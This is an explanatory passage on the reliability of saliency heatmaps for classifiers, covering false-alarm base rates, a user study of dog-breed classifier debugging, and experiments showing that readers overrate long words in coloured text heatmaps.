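A hospital can count how often its heatmaps highlight a rare marker, but however many it collects, it can't learn from them how often the method highlights the marker in classifiers that don't rely on it. A highlight is weak evidence if this false alarm rate is high. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 10 hospital classifiers relies on the marker, and that the method highlights it in 90% of those classifiers and 60% of the others. Out of 100 classifiers, the method highlights the marker in 9 that rely on it and 54 that don't, so only 14% of the classifiers with a highlighted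 marker rely on it. If the false alarm rate were 10%, the figure would be 50%. Estimating the rate requires classifiers whose use of the marker is known, or a test in which someone adds and removes the marker.

For the same reason, a clinic whose heatmaps highlight rare marks more often than common ones can't conclude that the method exaggerates rare marks.

### Whether people use the heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap helps only if people take it into account. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* asked 54 people to imagine they were testing dog breed classifiers for a company. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives median ratings.

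| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mostly because of its wrong predictions rather than its heatmaps. They gave the same reason for rejecting a classifier tested on breeds absent from its training data and one whose last layer had random weights. They were less sure about the classifier that had learned to rely on the background. Most said its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. When integrated gradients produced the heatmaps, its median rating was the same as the normal classifier's.

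The task made predictions unusually easy to use, because people could see for themselves that the predicted breed was wrong. A doctor looking at a scan of an unknown disease can't check the answer this way and may rely more on the heatmap. The study doesn't show how well that would work.

### Long words and bright colours

People can also misread accurate scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short English reviews each, with every word on a coloured background that was deeper for higher scores. The participants then rated how important one of the words had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so a word's colour was the only guide to its importance.

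Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But at the same depth of colour, people rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words got higher ratings because the coloured area behind them was larger. People also gave higher ratings to words that express strong feelings, which suggests that they confused how much a word influenced the model with how much it would have influenced them.

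The team repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, and then with 60 new participants and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which properties of a word significantly affected the ratings.

| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency in the language | No | No | Yes |
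| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Strength of feeling | Yes | Not tested | No |

Length was the only factor that had an effect in all three experiments. Frequency had an effect once, but with about thirty tests in total, one or two would be expected to come out significant at the 5% level by chance.

Rare words tend to be longer, which may make them seem more important in a heatmap than their scores warrant. A reader who sees "atelectasis" and "the" in the same shade may think the model relied mainly on the technical term. Researchers who asked only for readers' impressions would then mistake this effect of the display for a fault in the attribution method.

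This error is easier to correct than the others. When Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bar heights instead of coloured backgrounds, word length no longer affected the ratings.
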